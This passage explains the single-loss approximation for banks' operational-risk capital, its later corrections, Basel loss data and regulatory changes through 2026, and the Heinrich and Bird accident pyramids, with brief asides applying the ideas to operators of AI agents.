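Here θ is a scale in money. Setting this probability equal to (1 − κ)/λ and solving for x gives

Q_S(κ) ≈ θ · [(λ/(1 − κ))^(1/α) − 1]

Suppose λ is 100, θ is €10,000 and α is 1.5. Then λ/(1 − κ) is 100,000, and raising it to the power 1/1.5 gives about 2,154. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by €10,000 gives a 99.9 percent quantile of about €21.5 million. The average loss is θ/(α − 1), or €20,000, so the average yearly total is €2 million. If the bank could show that it already budgeted for this expected loss, the Committee's rules let it hold capital only for the rest of the €21.5 million.

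The next table repeats the calculation for tail indices across the range that Böcker and Klüppelberg attribute to Moscadelli, with λ and θ unchanged.

| Tail index α | Median single loss | Average yearly total | 99.9% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | €5,000 | €1.4 million | €8.7 million |
| 1.5 | €5,900 | €2 million | €21.5 million |
| 1.1 | €8,800 | €10 million | €351 million |
| 0.7 | €16,900 | infinite | €139 billion |

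From the top row to the bottom, the median loss slightly more than triples, while the quantile rises about 16,000-fold. A bank whose typical loss is €16,900 would need €139 billion in capital, which is roughly the absurdity Cirillo and Taleb had in mind.

Even the difference between an α of 1.5 and an α of 1.1 is hard to detect in one bank's records. Cirillo and Taleb mention a rule of thumb that puts the threshold at the largest 5 percent of losses. A bank with 100 losses a year has 50 losses above that threshold after ten years. If the true α is 1.5, the standard error of the estimate of 1/α is then about 0.24, which is also the gap between 1/1.5 and 1/1.1. So a bank could easily mistake one α for the other, although an α of 1.1 requires 16 times as much capital.

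### Lognormal and Weibull losses

The same steps give closed forms for two other common severity distributions. In the lognormal formula, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the loss, and Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. The Weibull tail is e^(−(x/θ)^β), with β below 1. The estimates in the last column assume 100 losses a year, averaging €20,000 each.

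| Severity | Quantile of the yearly total at level κ | Estimate at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | θ · [(λ/(1 − κ))^(1/α) − 1] | €21.5 million |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | exp[μ − σ · Φ⁻¹((1 − κ)/λ)] | €13.7 million |
| Weibull, β = 0.5 | θ · [ln(λ/(1 − κ))]^(1/β) | €1.3 million |

The Weibull estimate is plainly wrong, because a one-in-1,000-year total must be higher than the average yearly total of €2 million. The theorem does apply, since the Weibull distribution is subexponential, but with 100 losses a year, 99.9 percent is not nearly far enough into the tail for the approximation to be accurate.

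### Small losses drop out

Böcker and Klüppelberg point out that the quantile depends on the tail of the severity distribution, not on its body, where most losses fall. A bank that wants only the quantile therefore does not need to model small losses.

In the Pareto example with α = 1.5, about 65 of the 100 yearly losses are below €10,000. If the bank never records them, λ falls to about 35, but a recorded loss is about 2.8 times as likely to exceed any given high level. The two changes cancel, so the estimate is €21.5 million either way.

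Böcker, in *Operational risk*, a short supplement to the 2005 article, applied the formula to losses that follow a generalized Pareto distribution above a threshold. Horbenko and colleagues, who call the formula the single-loss approximation, give a version that can be written as

Q_S(κ) ≈ u + s · [(λ_u/(1 − κ))^(1/α) − 1]

where λ_u is the average number of losses a year above the threshold u. The total number of losses no longer appears. By the same reasoning, an operator of AI agents could leave all its minor errors out of the calculation, as long as it knew how often larger losses occurred and how quickly they became rarer with size.

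Small losses can still affect the estimate if the analyst fits one curve to all the data. Most losses are small, so they largely determine the fitted α, even if the largest losses follow a different curve. Fitting only the largest losses avoids this but makes the result depend heavily on a few records. Horbenko and colleagues note that in a sample of 5,000 losses, five freak observations are enough to make an estimate of the 99.9 percent severity quantile meaningless.

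### How much the count matters

The formula uses only the average number of losses per year. A bank with a mean of 100 losses a year and a standard deviation of 10 gets the same estimate as one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 50. Böcker and Klüppelberg conclude that a bank need not choose between a Poisson distribution for the count and a more variable one, such as the negative binomial.

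The average number of losses, λ, still matters, because doubling it multiplies the Pareto quantile by about 2^(1/α). With α = 1.5 the factor is 1.59, and the estimate rises from €21.5 million to €34.2 million. With α = 1.1 the factor is 1.88, and when α is below 1 the quantile more than doubles. Doubling λ raises the lognormal estimate in the table above by only 36 percent and the Weibull estimate by only 12 percent.

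All of this assumes that the additional losses come from the same severity distribution as the others. Even then, an error in the count distorts the estimate far less than an error in the tail index. Lowering α from 1.5 to 1.1 raises the estimate as much as increasing the number of losses from 100 to about 6,600 a year.

Time has the same effect as frequency in the formula, because a bank expects λt losses over t years. For Pareto severities, the quantile therefore grows roughly in proportion to t^(1/α). With α = 1.5, the 99.9 percent quantile over ten years is about €100 million, or 4.6 times the one-year figure. Risk managers often multiply by the square root of time instead, which would give €68 million. That rule comes from the central limit theorem, which describes how the sum of many losses with finite variance varies around its mean. An extreme quantile under a heavy tail depends on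 one huge loss, which has ten times as many chances to occur over ten years as over one.

### From the year's largest loss to the quantile

Böcker and Klüppelberg also relate the quantile to a figure that an experienced manager might be able to guess, the most probable size of the year's largest loss. If the number of losses is Poisson, the chance that none of them exceeds x is e^(−λP(X > x)). For Pareto severities, the largest loss is most likely to be close to

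θ · (αλ/(1 + α))^(1/α)

This amount and the quantile both grow in proportion to θ and to λ^(1/α). Dividing one by the other removes θ and λ, which leaves

Q_S(κ) ≈ ((1 + 1/α)/(1 − κ))^(1/α) × most probable largest loss

Böcker and Klüppelberg calculate the multiplier for several tail indices and quantile levels.

| Quantile level | α = 1.2 | α = 1.0 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 77 | 200 | 871 |
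| 99.9% | 524 | 2,000 | 15,496 |
| 99.95% | 934 | 4,000 | 36,857 |

If a manager expects the year's largest loss to be about €1 million, the 99.9 percent quantile is €524 million with α = 1.2 and about €15.5 billion with α = 0.8. The manager's guess replaces λ and θ, but the bank still needs a good estimate of α.

Böcker and Klüppelberg suggest relying on expert judgment because a reliable statistical estimate would need the largest annual loss from a great many years, and a bank's business changes too much over such a period. But an expert may well have a different figure in mind from the one the formula needs, which is the most probable largest loss. In the example with α = 1.5, that loss is about €153,000, and multiplying it by 141 gives the quantile of €21.5 million. The largest loss exceeds €153,000 in roughly four years out of five, and its median is €265,000. A manager who gave the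 median would arrive at a quantile of €37 million.

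## 2006 to 2016: how far off the formula is, and how it was corrected

At the 99.9 percent quantile that banks needed, the single-loss approximation can be almost exact or badly wrong, depending on the severity distribution and the number of losses.

Most of the error comes from ordinary losses, which the formula leaves out. They add roughly the average yearly total, λE(X), whatever the quantile. Far enough out in the tail, the year's one huge loss is so much larger that the theorem holds without them. At the 99.9 percent quantile, they may still add up to more than the huge loss.

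### Two lognormal severities

Suppose a company has a Poisson number of losses with a mean of 100, and the logarithm of each loss is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The formula uses the size that one loss in 100,000 exceeds, which is e^(4.265σ).

With σ = 1, the formula gives a 99.9 percent quantile of about 71, which the yearly total should exceed only once in 1,000 years. But the average loss is 1.65, so the average yearly total is 165, and the total exceeds 71 in practically every year. The true quantile is roughly 270.

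With σ = 2, the average yearly total is 739, and the formula estimates the quantile at 5,063. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (Shevchenko, 2010) gives the true quantile as 5,853. The estimate is 13.5 percent too low but still usable for many purposes.

Shevchenko also tried approximating the yearly total by a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. For σ = 2, this gives about 2,430, less than half the true quantile. For σ = 1, it gives about 249, much closer to the true quantile than the single-loss result. With this milder severity, totals at the 99.9 percent level still behave like sums of many moderate losses, and Shevchenko calls the single-loss approximation "very bad" in this case.

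The theorem applies to both severities, but when σ = 1, the single-loss quantile reaches ten times the average total only at a level the company would exceed about once in 150 billion years.

### Adding the ordinary losses back

If one loss is huge, the others still add about λE(X). The total then exceeds x when the huge loss exceeds x − λE(X), so

P(S > x) ≈ λ · P(X > x − λE(X))

Solving for the quantile as before gives

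Q_S(κ) ≈ Q_X(1 − (1 − κ)/λ) + λE(X)

The second term is the mean correction, which Böcker and Sprittulla proposed in *Operational VAR: meaningful means* (2006) for severities with a finite mean. Their version adds (λ − 1)E(X), since one of the λ losses is the huge one. For a Poisson count, later work supports the full λE(X), because one huge loss does not change the average number of other losses. The difference is trivial for 100 losses a year.

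The next table applies Böcker and Sprittulla's correction to both examples. Its fourth row adds a term for the variability of the ordinary losses, taken from *Percentiles of sums of heavy-tailed random variables* (Hernández, Tejero and colleagues, 2012).

| | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly total | 165 | 739 |
| Single-loss formula | 71 | 5,063 |
| With the mean correction | 234 | 5,795 |
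| With the variability term as well | 263 | 5,842 |
| True 99.9% quantile | about 270 | 5,853 |

For σ = 2, the mean correction reduces the error from 13.5 percent to 1 percent. For σ = 1, it turns an absurd answer into one that is about an eighth too low. The variability term matters because a year's ordinary losses may add up to more than average, and then the largest loss can be smaller and still take the total past the quantile.

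Shevchenko also computed the quantile for other loss counts with σ = 2. The formula's error relative to these results grows with the count.

| Average losses a year | Single-loss formula | With λE(X) added | Computed quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 104.9 (0.5% low) | 105.6 (0.2% high) | 105.4 |
| 10 | 1,699 (4.5% low) | 1,773 (0.3% low) | 1,779 |
| 100 | 5,063 (13.5% low) | 5,802 (0.9% low) | 5,853 |
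| 1,000 | 13,451 (36% low) | 20,841 (1.5% low) | 21,149 |

Raising the number of losses from 10 to 1,000 multiplies the average total by 100 but the single-loss quantile by only 8. Ordinary losses therefore make up a growing share of the extreme total.

The correction also depends on how much the count varies, which the original formula ignores. Hernández and colleagues give the general correction as (λ + D − 1)E(X), where D is the variance of the count divided by its mean, which is 1 for a Poisson count. If the count has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 50, D is 25, and the correction rises from 100 to 124 times the average loss. The correction is larger because a year with many losses is more likely to include a huge one, so years with a huge loss also tend to have more ordinary losses. With σ = 2, the larger correction raises the estimate by only 3 percent.

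### Degen's error term

In *The Calculation of Minimum Regulatory Capital using Single-Loss Approximations*, Degen (2010) described Böcker and Sprittulla's findings as essentially empirical, gave an analytical justification for them, and warned against using the uncorrected formula naively. In a talk that year, *Diversification Benefits*, Degen reported that at least one "systemically important" bank was using it to calculate regulatory capital, although nobody had yet studied its accuracy in detail.

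Degen's example was a sum of up to 100 Pareto losses with α = 2. If the smallest possible loss is 1, the single-loss quantile for 100 losses is 316 and the average total is 200. The formula is therefore about 40 percent too low at 99.9 percent, even though each loss has infinite variance.

For a Poisson number of Pareto losses with α above 1, Degen's leading term for the relative error is

−λ^(1 − 1/α) · (1 − κ)^(1/α) / (1 − 1/α)

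Apart from the minus sign, this is the average yearly total divided by the single-loss quantile. It grows with λ and shrinks as the quantile level rises. A heavier tail usually reduces it too, but the last factor becomes very large as α approaches 1, which causes a problem described below.

Hess, in *Can the single-loss approximation method compete with the standard monte carlo simulation*, shared Degen's criticism but found the formula's results "astonishingly exact" for a commercial database of operational losses. The two findings are compatible because the formula works well when the tail is heavy enough relative to the number of losses. A good result on one database therefore does not carry over to a company with lighter tails or many more losses.

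Peters, Targino and Shevchenko (2013), in *Understanding Operational Risk Capital Approximations*, likewise warn that these approximations may be inaccurate away from the limit, and note that regulatory standards and good practice often call for numerical calculations alongside them. Shevchenko's fastest numerical method, based on Fourier transforms, took about eight seconds on an ordinary laptop for the case with 1,000 losses a year. But a closed formula is still useful when an analyst needs thousands of estimates.

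### When the mean is infinite

The mean correction cannot work when α is 1 or below, because E(X) is infinite. But the ordinary losses in a year still have a finite sum, so the correction must instead use an average that leaves out the part of the tail beyond the quantile.

For α = 1, Degen's second-order analysis replaces E(X) with

μ_F(x) = ∫ P(X > s) ds

where the integral runs from 0 to x and x is the single-loss quantile. This is the average loss if every loss above x counts as exactly x, so it is always finite.

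Shevchenko gives results for a severity of this kind, with P(X > x) = 1/(1 + x). For 1,000 losses a year, the single-loss quantile is 999,999 and the capped average is about 13.8. Adding 1,000 times that average to the single-loss quantile gives 1.0138 million, while the computed quantile is 1.0128 million. The uncorrected formula is 1.3 percent too low, compared with 36 percent for the lognormal with σ = 2 and the same number of losses.

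For α below 1, the capped average has to be multiplied by a constant that depends on α. The correction is then a fixed fraction of the single-loss quantile, however many losses there are. With α = 0.7, it adds about 0.17 percent at the 99.9 percent level. The correction is zero at α = 0.5, where Hernández and colleagues could use the Lévy distribution to compare the formula with an exact answer. For sums of 100 or 1,000 Lévy-distributed losses, the uncorrected formula is off by about one part in two million at the 99.9 percent level.

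Published versions differ in the sign of the correction for α just below 1. Hernández and colleagues add it, while *Fast, Accurate, Straightforward Extreme Quantiles of Compound Loss Distributions* (Opdyke, 2017) subtracts it when restating Degen's formula. The correction must be added, because the true quantile is above the single-loss quantile at α = 1 and changes smoothly as α falls below 1.

### The trouble near a tail index of 1

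The mean correction can make the estimate worse when α is slightly above 1. The mean is then finite but very large, and most of it comes from losses far beyond the 99.9 percent quantile. Adding the full mean therefore counts losses that almost never occur in the years the estimate is supposed to describe.

Opdyke tested this with twelve severity distributions and an average of 25 losses a year. The benchmark for each was a simulation of a billion years. Ten of the distributions had an α of about 1.01, and the other two were lognormal. For a generalized Pareto severity, the mean-corrected formula gave $125.4 million, 10 percent above the simulated quantile of $114.0 million. Without the correction, the estimate would have been about $113.1 million, less than 1 percent too low.

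The worst case was the loggamma distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a gamma distribution. Its average loss was about $6.1 billion, although the 99.9 percent quantile of the yearly total was $113 million. The mean-corrected estimate was $152 billion, more than 1,300 times too high. Without the correction, the estimate was about $113 million, almost exactly right.

Opdyke avoids using the formulas in the region where they diverge, which for most severities runs from an α of about 1.18 down to 0.87. Within that region, Opdyke interpolates between the capped-average correction at α = 1 and the ordinary corrections at either end.

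Hernández and colleagues avoid the problem differently. They split the total into the largest loss and the rest, then expand the quantile as a series. The first term is the quantile of the largest loss. The second is roughly λ times the average of losses below that quantile, and later terms use the variance and higher moments of the same losses. Because these averages leave out larger losses, the same series works whether α is above or below 1.

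Hernández and colleagues found that adding correction terms improves accuracy up to a point and then reduces it, and that three corrections were enough for most practical purposes. Opdyke used two in the comparison below, which shows the average absolute error.

| Method | Error at 99.9% | Error at 99.97% |
|---|---|---|
| Single-loss formula with mean correction | 9.6%, excluding loggamma | 3.0%, excluding loggamma |
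| Opdyke's interpolation | 0.23% | 0.13% |
| Hernández and colleagues' series | 0.14% | 0.10% |

A bank could run into this problem even if its true α was not especially close to 1, because it had to estimate α from data. Opdyke simulated banks with a true α of 1.18 and ten years of losses, and fitted a severity curve to each bank's record. In one of the more extreme batches of 1,000 simulated banks, the mean-corrected estimates averaged $75.3 million, compared with $35.2 million for the interpolated ones and a true quantile of $32.5 million. The two methods' medians were almost identical. A few banks with a fitted α very close to 1 caused the difference in averages, including one with a mean-corrected estimate of $35.7 billion.

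These refinements reduce only the formula's approximation error. They assume the analyst knows the severity distribution and its parameters. Opdyke cites an example by Shevchenko in which, even with a fairly light-tailed lognormal severity, estimating the quantile to within 10 percent would take 50,000 to 100,000 years of loss data. A 0.2 percent error in the formula matters little compared with the error from estimating the parameters.

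### A hundred losses and a billion losses

The mean correction accounts for the average of the ordinary losses but not for how much their sum varies from year to year. With enough losses, this variation can be larger than any single loss likely to occur.

A theorem published by Nagaev in 1979 gives the boundary for a fixed number n of independent losses with mean μ, standard deviation σ and a power-law tail with α above 2. As Stonner (2026), in *Large deviations for the branching random walk with heavy-tailed associated random walk*, restates it,

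P(S > nμ + t) ≈ n · P(X > t)

when n is large and t is at least aσ√(n ln n), where a is any constant greater than √(α − 2). Here t is the amount by which the total exceeds its average. One large loss explains the total only if this excess is above the boundary.

The boundary comes from comparing two ways of reaching the same total. Many losses can each be a little larger than usual, with a probability close to that of a bell curve, or one loss can supply the whole excess, with probability n · P(X > t). As the excess grows, the bell curve falls slowly at first and then much faster than the power law, so a single large loss eventually becomes the more likely way to reach the total. *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables* (2023) derives the threshold from this comparison.

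Pareto losses with α = 3 and a mean of 1 have a standard deviation σ of 0.58. Since √(α − 2) = 1, the boundary is about σ√(n ln n).

| | 100 losses | 1 billion losses |
|---|---|---|
| Average total | 100 | 1 billion |
| Excess at the boundary | 12.4 | 83,000 |
| Excess as a share of the average | 12% | 0.008% |
| Chance that one loss supplies the excess | 1 in 64 | 1 in 1.9 million |

As a percentage of the average total, the boundary is much closer with a billion losses a year than with 100, but far fewer years reach it. With 100 losses, about one year in 64 reaches the boundary, so one large loss is the likelier explanation for a one-in-1,000 year. With a billion losses, only about one year in two million is bad enough for one large loss to be the likelier explanation.

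With a billion losses, the one-in-1,000-year total is about 56,000 above average, while the largest loss exceeds about 6,700 only once in 1,000 years. The bad year therefore comes from many small deviations, not from one large loss as the approximation implies. The mean-corrected estimate is still within 0.01 percent of the total, because almost all of the total is the average. But it understates the excess over the average by a factor of about eight, which matters to a company that has already budgeted for the average.

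When α is between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite, and the total of n losses typically varies by an amount of order n^(1/α), which is also the typical size of the largest loss. One large loss therefore becomes the main explanation for a large total at about the same level of rarity, whether there are a thousand losses or a billion.

*Large deviations for random walks under subexponentiality* (Denisov, Dieker and Shneer, 2008) extends the analysis to subexponential severities in general and identifies two requirements for the formula to hold. First, it must be unlikely that many moderate losses add up to the total. Second, the usual variation in the other losses must be too small to noticeably change the tail probability of the large one. For a Pareto severity with α above 2, the first requirement determines how large the excess must be. For a Weibull severity with shape 0.5, the second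 one does, and the excess must be large compared with n itself. This helps explain why the formula gave an impossible answer for the earlier bank with Weibull losses.

A cap on individual losses also changes how a large excess typically arises. *Large deviation probabilities for sums of censored random variables* (Chong and Borovkov, 2025) studies losses capped at a level that is high compared with √(n ln n). An excess between two and three times the cap typically comes from three large losses, and one between three and four times the cap typically comes from four.

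### Comparing the quantile with the mean total

A reader can check a single-loss quantile estimate, Q, by comparing it with the average yearly total, M. The uncorrected estimate is too low by a fraction of roughly M/(Q + M). For the four lognormal cases with σ = 2, this gives errors of 0.7, 4, 13 and 35 percent, close to the actual errors of 0.5, 4.5, 13.5 and 36 percent.

If M is less than a tenth of Q, the uncorrected formula is probably adequate. If M is a larger fraction of Q, the analyst should add M. If M is close to Q or above it, ordinary losses make up much of the extreme total, and the analyst should compute the distribution numerically.

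The test can mislead when α is close to 1, as in the loggamma example, where M was more than 1,000 times Q but the uncorrected formula was accurate. In such cases, M should be the average total calculated with each loss capped at Q. An average from a few years of records is often close to this capped average, because such records rarely contain a loss as large as Q.

The number of losses at which M equals Q rises steeply as the tail gets heavier. For the Pareto severity in the earlier bank example, M equals the 99.9 percent single-loss quantile at about 1,000 losses a year if α is 2, 125,000 if α is 1.5, and 10^19 if α is 1.1.

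## 2008 to 2026: what bank losses showed and why regulators dropped the models

Most tests of the single-loss approximation used simulated losses, but real bank losses were also highly concentrated. The Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) covers 10.6 million losses from 119 banks, worth €59.6 billion. The 20 largest losses made up 29.5 percent of that amount. The records end in late 2007 or early 2008, before the worst of the financial crisis.

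The Committee also sorted losses by size. It used only periods in which each bank reported steadily, and it did not subtract recoveries from the losses. The shares below are calculated from its counts and amounts.

| Size of loss | Number of losses | Share of events | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below €20,000 | 9,897,083 | 98.5% | 19% |
| €20,000 to €100,000 | 121,533 | 1.2% | 8% |
| €100,000 to €1 million | 30,598 | 0.3% | 13% |
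| €1 million to €10 million | 3,208 | 0.03% | 14% |
| €10 million to €100 million | 333 | 0.003% | 13% |
| €100 million or more | 41 | 0.0004% | 34% |

Total losses are nearly equal across the three bands between €100,000 and €100 million, as they would be under a Pareto tail with α close to 1. There were 34,180 losses of at least €100,000, 3,582 of at least €1 million, 374 of at least €10 million and 41 of at least €100 million. Each tenfold increase in the threshold divides the count by 9.1 to 9.6, which implies an α of 0.96 to 0.98. That is within the range Moscadelli found in the 2002 survey, though pooling banks of very different sizes may again make the tail look heavier than it is at any single bank.

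The theorem concerns a single bank's extreme years, so the pooled figures are only indirect evidence for it. Among banks with at least one loss of €100 million or more, such losses made up a median of 42 percent of a bank's total losses over several years. If a bank had only one such loss, that loss would usually have made up a larger share of the total for its own year than for the whole period.

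### Steady counts and unsteady totals

The Committee's yearly figures allow a direct comparison of counts with money. They cover losses of €20,000 or more.

| Year | Losses per bank | Money lost per bank |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 292 | €345 million |
| 2003 | 249 | €83 million |
| 2004 | 326 | €106 million |
| 2005 | 308 | €90 million |
| 2006 | 316 | €65 million |
| 2007 | 313 | €67 million |

The most expensive year had the second-lowest number of losses. The comparison is rough because only 35 banks supplied data for 2002, compared with 117 for 2007. But the pattern also appears among the larger banks that were using or preparing their own models. Between 2002 and 2003, their average number of losses rose from 340 to 365, while the average amount lost per bank fell from €460 million to €138 million.

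The Basel Committee traced the high 2002 total in North America to a few large losses from accounting fraud at several corporate clients. The more common losses, processing errors and external fraud, together made up 57 percent of events but only 33 percent of the money lost. Failures in dealing with clients and products, a category that includes the accounting cases, made up 18 percent of events and 52 percent of the money. About 100 of the roughly 32,600 losses each year were corporate finance losses in that category, and they accounted for 26 percent of the money.

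Most banks could not have learned this from their own records. At the median bank, processing errors cost more than any other type of loss. Client and product failures ranked first in the pooled data only because a few banks had lost enormous amounts to them.

### Société Générale and the mortgage settlements

In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had built up huge unauthorized positions in stock-index futures. The bank lost €4.9 billion, which Peters and colleagues list among their examples of extreme single losses. That was about 34 times what the average bank with its own model had lost in all of 2007, counting losses of €20,000 or more. Treating it as one loss, as with Barings, means grouping many trades with a common cause. Société Générale survived, unlike Barings, and reported a profit of €947 million for 2007 even after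 charging the loss to that year.

Banks had tried to imagine losses beyond those in their records. In the scenarios they gave the Committee, the typical bank expected a loss above €88 million once in 100 years and one above €194 million once in 1,000 years, which implies an α of about 2.9. With an α of 1, as in the pooled losses, the 1-in-1,000-year loss would have been about €880 million. The typical bank was much smaller than Société Générale, which would explain smaller amounts in its scenarios, but not why the imagined losses became rarer so quickly as they got larger.

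The largest losses of the following years came from American mortgages. In August 2014 Bank of America agreed to a $16.65 billion settlement with the US Justice Department and other authorities over mortgage securities and loans. About $9.65 billion was cash, and the rest was consumer relief. The bank's profit for the year was $4.8 billion. Much of the conduct had taken place at Countrywide and Merrill Lynch before Bank of America bought them, so its own loss records from that time would have given little warning.

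JPMorgan Chase had settled similar claims for $13 billion in November 2013, and Citigroup for $7 billion in July 2014. If three banks each had an independent 1 percent chance of such a loss in a given year, all three would suffer one in the same year only once in a million years on average. The three settlements came within nine months of one another because the banks had sold similar securities in the same housing boom and faced the same authorities afterwards. Treating each settlement as a single loss accounts for the dependence among thousands of loans at one bank, but not the dependence between banks. Losses from copies of one AI model can be dependent in a similar way, because the copies can share a fault.

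### One loss can decide the capital figure

Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006), in *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*, had already examined how very heavy tails affect banks' calculations. In the LDA, or loss distribution approach, a bank models the frequency and severity of losses separately and then combines them. They were especially concerned with severity distributions with an infinite mean, and described a "one loss causes ruin" problem.

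Severities with an infinite mean are easy to produce. Chen and Wang point out that 1 divided by a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1 has one. The result follows an exact Pareto distribution with α = 1, a value close to the slope of the pooled bank losses.

An infinite mean also reverses the usual effect of diversification. Suppose a bank has two independent business lines whose losses follow the same Pareto distribution. Combining them doubles λ. With α = 1.5, this multiplies the single-loss quantile by 1.59, so the combined bank needs 21 percent less capital than the two lines need separately. With α = 0.7, the factor is 2.69, and the combined bank needs 35 percent more. In the 2008 exercise, the median bank with its own model took a 22 percent reduction for diversification, compared with adding up the capital for each category. If any category had an infinite mean, that reduction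 may well have been unjustified.

Even when the mean is finite, one loss can change the estimate greatly. Suppose a bank has recorded 50 losses above a threshold in ten years, and the standard estimate, which is based on the average logarithm of loss size divided by threshold, gives an α of 1.5. The 99.9 percent quantile is then about 292 times the threshold. One more loss of 100 times the threshold lowers the estimate of α to 1.34 and raises the quantile to 573 times the threshold. The bank's capital figure nearly doubles, even though a loss at least that large had about a 5 percent chance of occurring in those ten years under the original model.

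*Robust quantification of the exposure to operational risk* describes the same instability and proposes a limit on the largest possible single loss, which an expert would set on economic grounds and the regulator would approve. This makes the estimate more stable, but when the tail is very heavy, the limit can largely determine the estimate. The earlier bank with an α of 0.7 had a 99.9 percent quantile of €139 billion. If each loss is capped at €10 billion, the bank has a loss of that size about once in 160 years, so its 99.9 percent quantile is only slightly above €10 billion.

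### The Committee withdraws the models

In 2007, banks that used their own models held median capital of 10.8 percent of gross income, compared with 12.8 percent for banks using simpler methods. Yet the banks with models had more large losses, even after adjusting for size. They held a median of €16.9 million in capital for each annual loss of €100,000 or more, compared with €28.9 million at the other banks. The Basel Committee suggested that the banks with models recorded more losses partly because they kept better records and had more complex businesses.

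In March 2016 the Committee proposed to withdraw the models. It argued that they were too complex and that banks' modeling practices varied too widely, which made capital figures hard to compare and weakened confidence in them. The formula's sensitivity to the tail index helps explain these problems. Two competent analysts could reach very different capital figures from the same records, and a bank had an obvious interest in the lower one.

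In *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach for operational risk?*, Peters, Shevchenko, Hassani and Chapelle (2016) wanted regulators to standardize the models instead of abolishing them. They argued that the proposed replacement was unstable and insensitive to risk, and that it could require more capital from a combined bank than from its parts in total. The last objection is weaker if α is below 1, because the true quantile of the combined bank's losses can then also exceed the sum of its parts' quantiles.

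### Fifteen times the average loss

The Committee adopted its final standard in December 2017. The calculation starts with the business indicator, a measure of size based mainly on income from interest, fees and trading. The business component, B, is 12 percent of the first €1 billion of this indicator, 15 percent of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18 percent of anything above that. The loss component, L, is 15 times the bank's average yearly losses over the past ten years. For all but the smallest banks, the standard combines the two as

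capital = B × ln(e − 1 + (L/B)^0.8)

If L equals B, the logarithm is 1 and the capital is B. The formula does not include the number of losses. The average excludes losses below €20,000, which made up 98.5 percent of the events in the 2008 data.

A bank with a business indicator of €10 billion has a B of €1.47 billion. If it loses €98 million in an average year, L is also €1.47 billion, and its required capital is the same. A loss the size of Société Générale's would be more than three times that capital. If the bank survived, the loss would add €490 million to its ten-year average and raise the requirement to about €2.6 billion. Ten years later, the loss would drop out of the average and the requirement would fall, whether or not the bank had become safer.

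The 2016 proposal had given large losses extra weight. It multiplied average yearly losses by 7, then added 7 times the part from losses above €10 million and 5 times the part from losses above €100 million. Losses above €100 million therefore counted 19 times, and those below €10 million counted 7 times. The final standard counts both 15 times, which shifts weight from the largest losses towards more ordinary ones.

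The Committee reasoned that banks with larger past losses are more likely to have losses in future. That is plausible for losses common enough to occur many times in ten years, since a careless bank will probably stay careless. For the tail, the right multiple of the average depends on α. For a bank with 100 Pareto losses a year, the 99.9 percent quantile of the annual total is about 6 times its true average if α is 1.7, 15 times if α is 1.4, and 35 times if α is 1.1.

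The recorded average is also likely to be too low when the tail is heavy. With α = 1.1 and the same scale as in the earlier bank example, the true average is €10 million a year, but a typical ten-year record would give only about €5 million. Fifteen times that is €75 million, about a fifth of the 99.9 percent quantile of €351 million. A bank that happened to have a huge loss during the ten years would get a far higher figure, even if its underlying risk was the same.

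### The rules in late 2026

The standard lets national authorities set the logarithm to 1, so that past losses have no effect on the requirement. The European Union did this when its version took effect in January 2025, and the United Kingdom has done the same in its rules, which are due to apply from January 2027. Once both sets of rules apply, the minimum operational-risk capital in both places will depend on the size and type of a bank's business, and neither many small losses nor one enormous loss will change it directly.

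The United States is still finishing its version. Regulators proposed a package in March 2026, their second full attempt after one in July 2023 (Simpson Thacher, *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026). It would remove internal models for credit and operational risk (RegAlert, *Regulatory Capital Rule*, 2026). On December 1, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision told Congress that the central bank should finalize the rules that month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026). Gayed's *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (2026) gives December 10 as the date of the vote. Final rules would take effect two calendar quarters after adoption (Fox Rothschild, *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules*), or around the middle of 2027.

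## From 1931 to the present: counting minor accidents to predict major ones

Bank regulators leave most small losses out of their capital formula. Many workplace safety managers, by contrast, have counted minor accidents for almost a century because they believe major ones occur in proportion to them. This belief comes from the accident pyramid. If it also held for other kinds of loss, an operator could learn a good deal about serious losses from a log of small errors.

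### Heinrich's and Bird's pyramids

Herbert William Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published the first accident pyramid in 1931. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, he held that out of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury.

In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) put the number of incidents behind this ratio at about 50,000. Nobody can check the ratio, because the original data are not available and Heinrich defined the categories too loosely for others to repeat the study. It is also unclear whether the incidents came from one company or a whole industry.

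Frank Bird's 1969 study was much larger, covering about 1.75 million accidents reported by 297 companies. For each serious injury, Bird found about 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged only property and 600 near misses. The near-miss figure, which forms the base of Bird's pyramid, came from interviews with workers, whereas the other figures came from company reports.

Heinrich also believed that minor and major accidents generally have the same causes. Someone who slips on an oily floor may get up unhurt, bruise an elbow or fracture a skull, and the outcome is largely luck. Cleaning up the oil prevents all three. If every accident were like this, halving the number of accidents would also halve major injuries.

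In terms of the single-loss approximation, the pyramid assumes that the severity distribution stays fixed while the average accident count λ changes. Each accident has a 1 in 330 chance of causing a major injury, so the expected number of major injuries is λ/330. If this distribution also held for even larger losses, halving λ would roughly halve the chance of an extreme year.

The pyramid shape is weak evidence for this assumption, because losses form a pyramid whenever large ones are rarer than small ones. The bank losses in the 2008 exercise also form a steep pyramid, but the number of losses at each bank was a poor guide to how much money it lost.

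A pyramid can also combine accidents that have nothing to do with one another. Suppose a factory has an average of λ₁ slips and λ₂ gas leaks a year, with severities X₁ and X₂. Its exceedance rate at x is then

λ₁ · P(X₁ > x) + λ₂ · P(X₂ > x)

If slips are common and leaks are rare, λ₁ makes up nearly all of the count. But no slip can destroy the factory, so at a high enough x only the leaks matter, however many slips the factory prevents.

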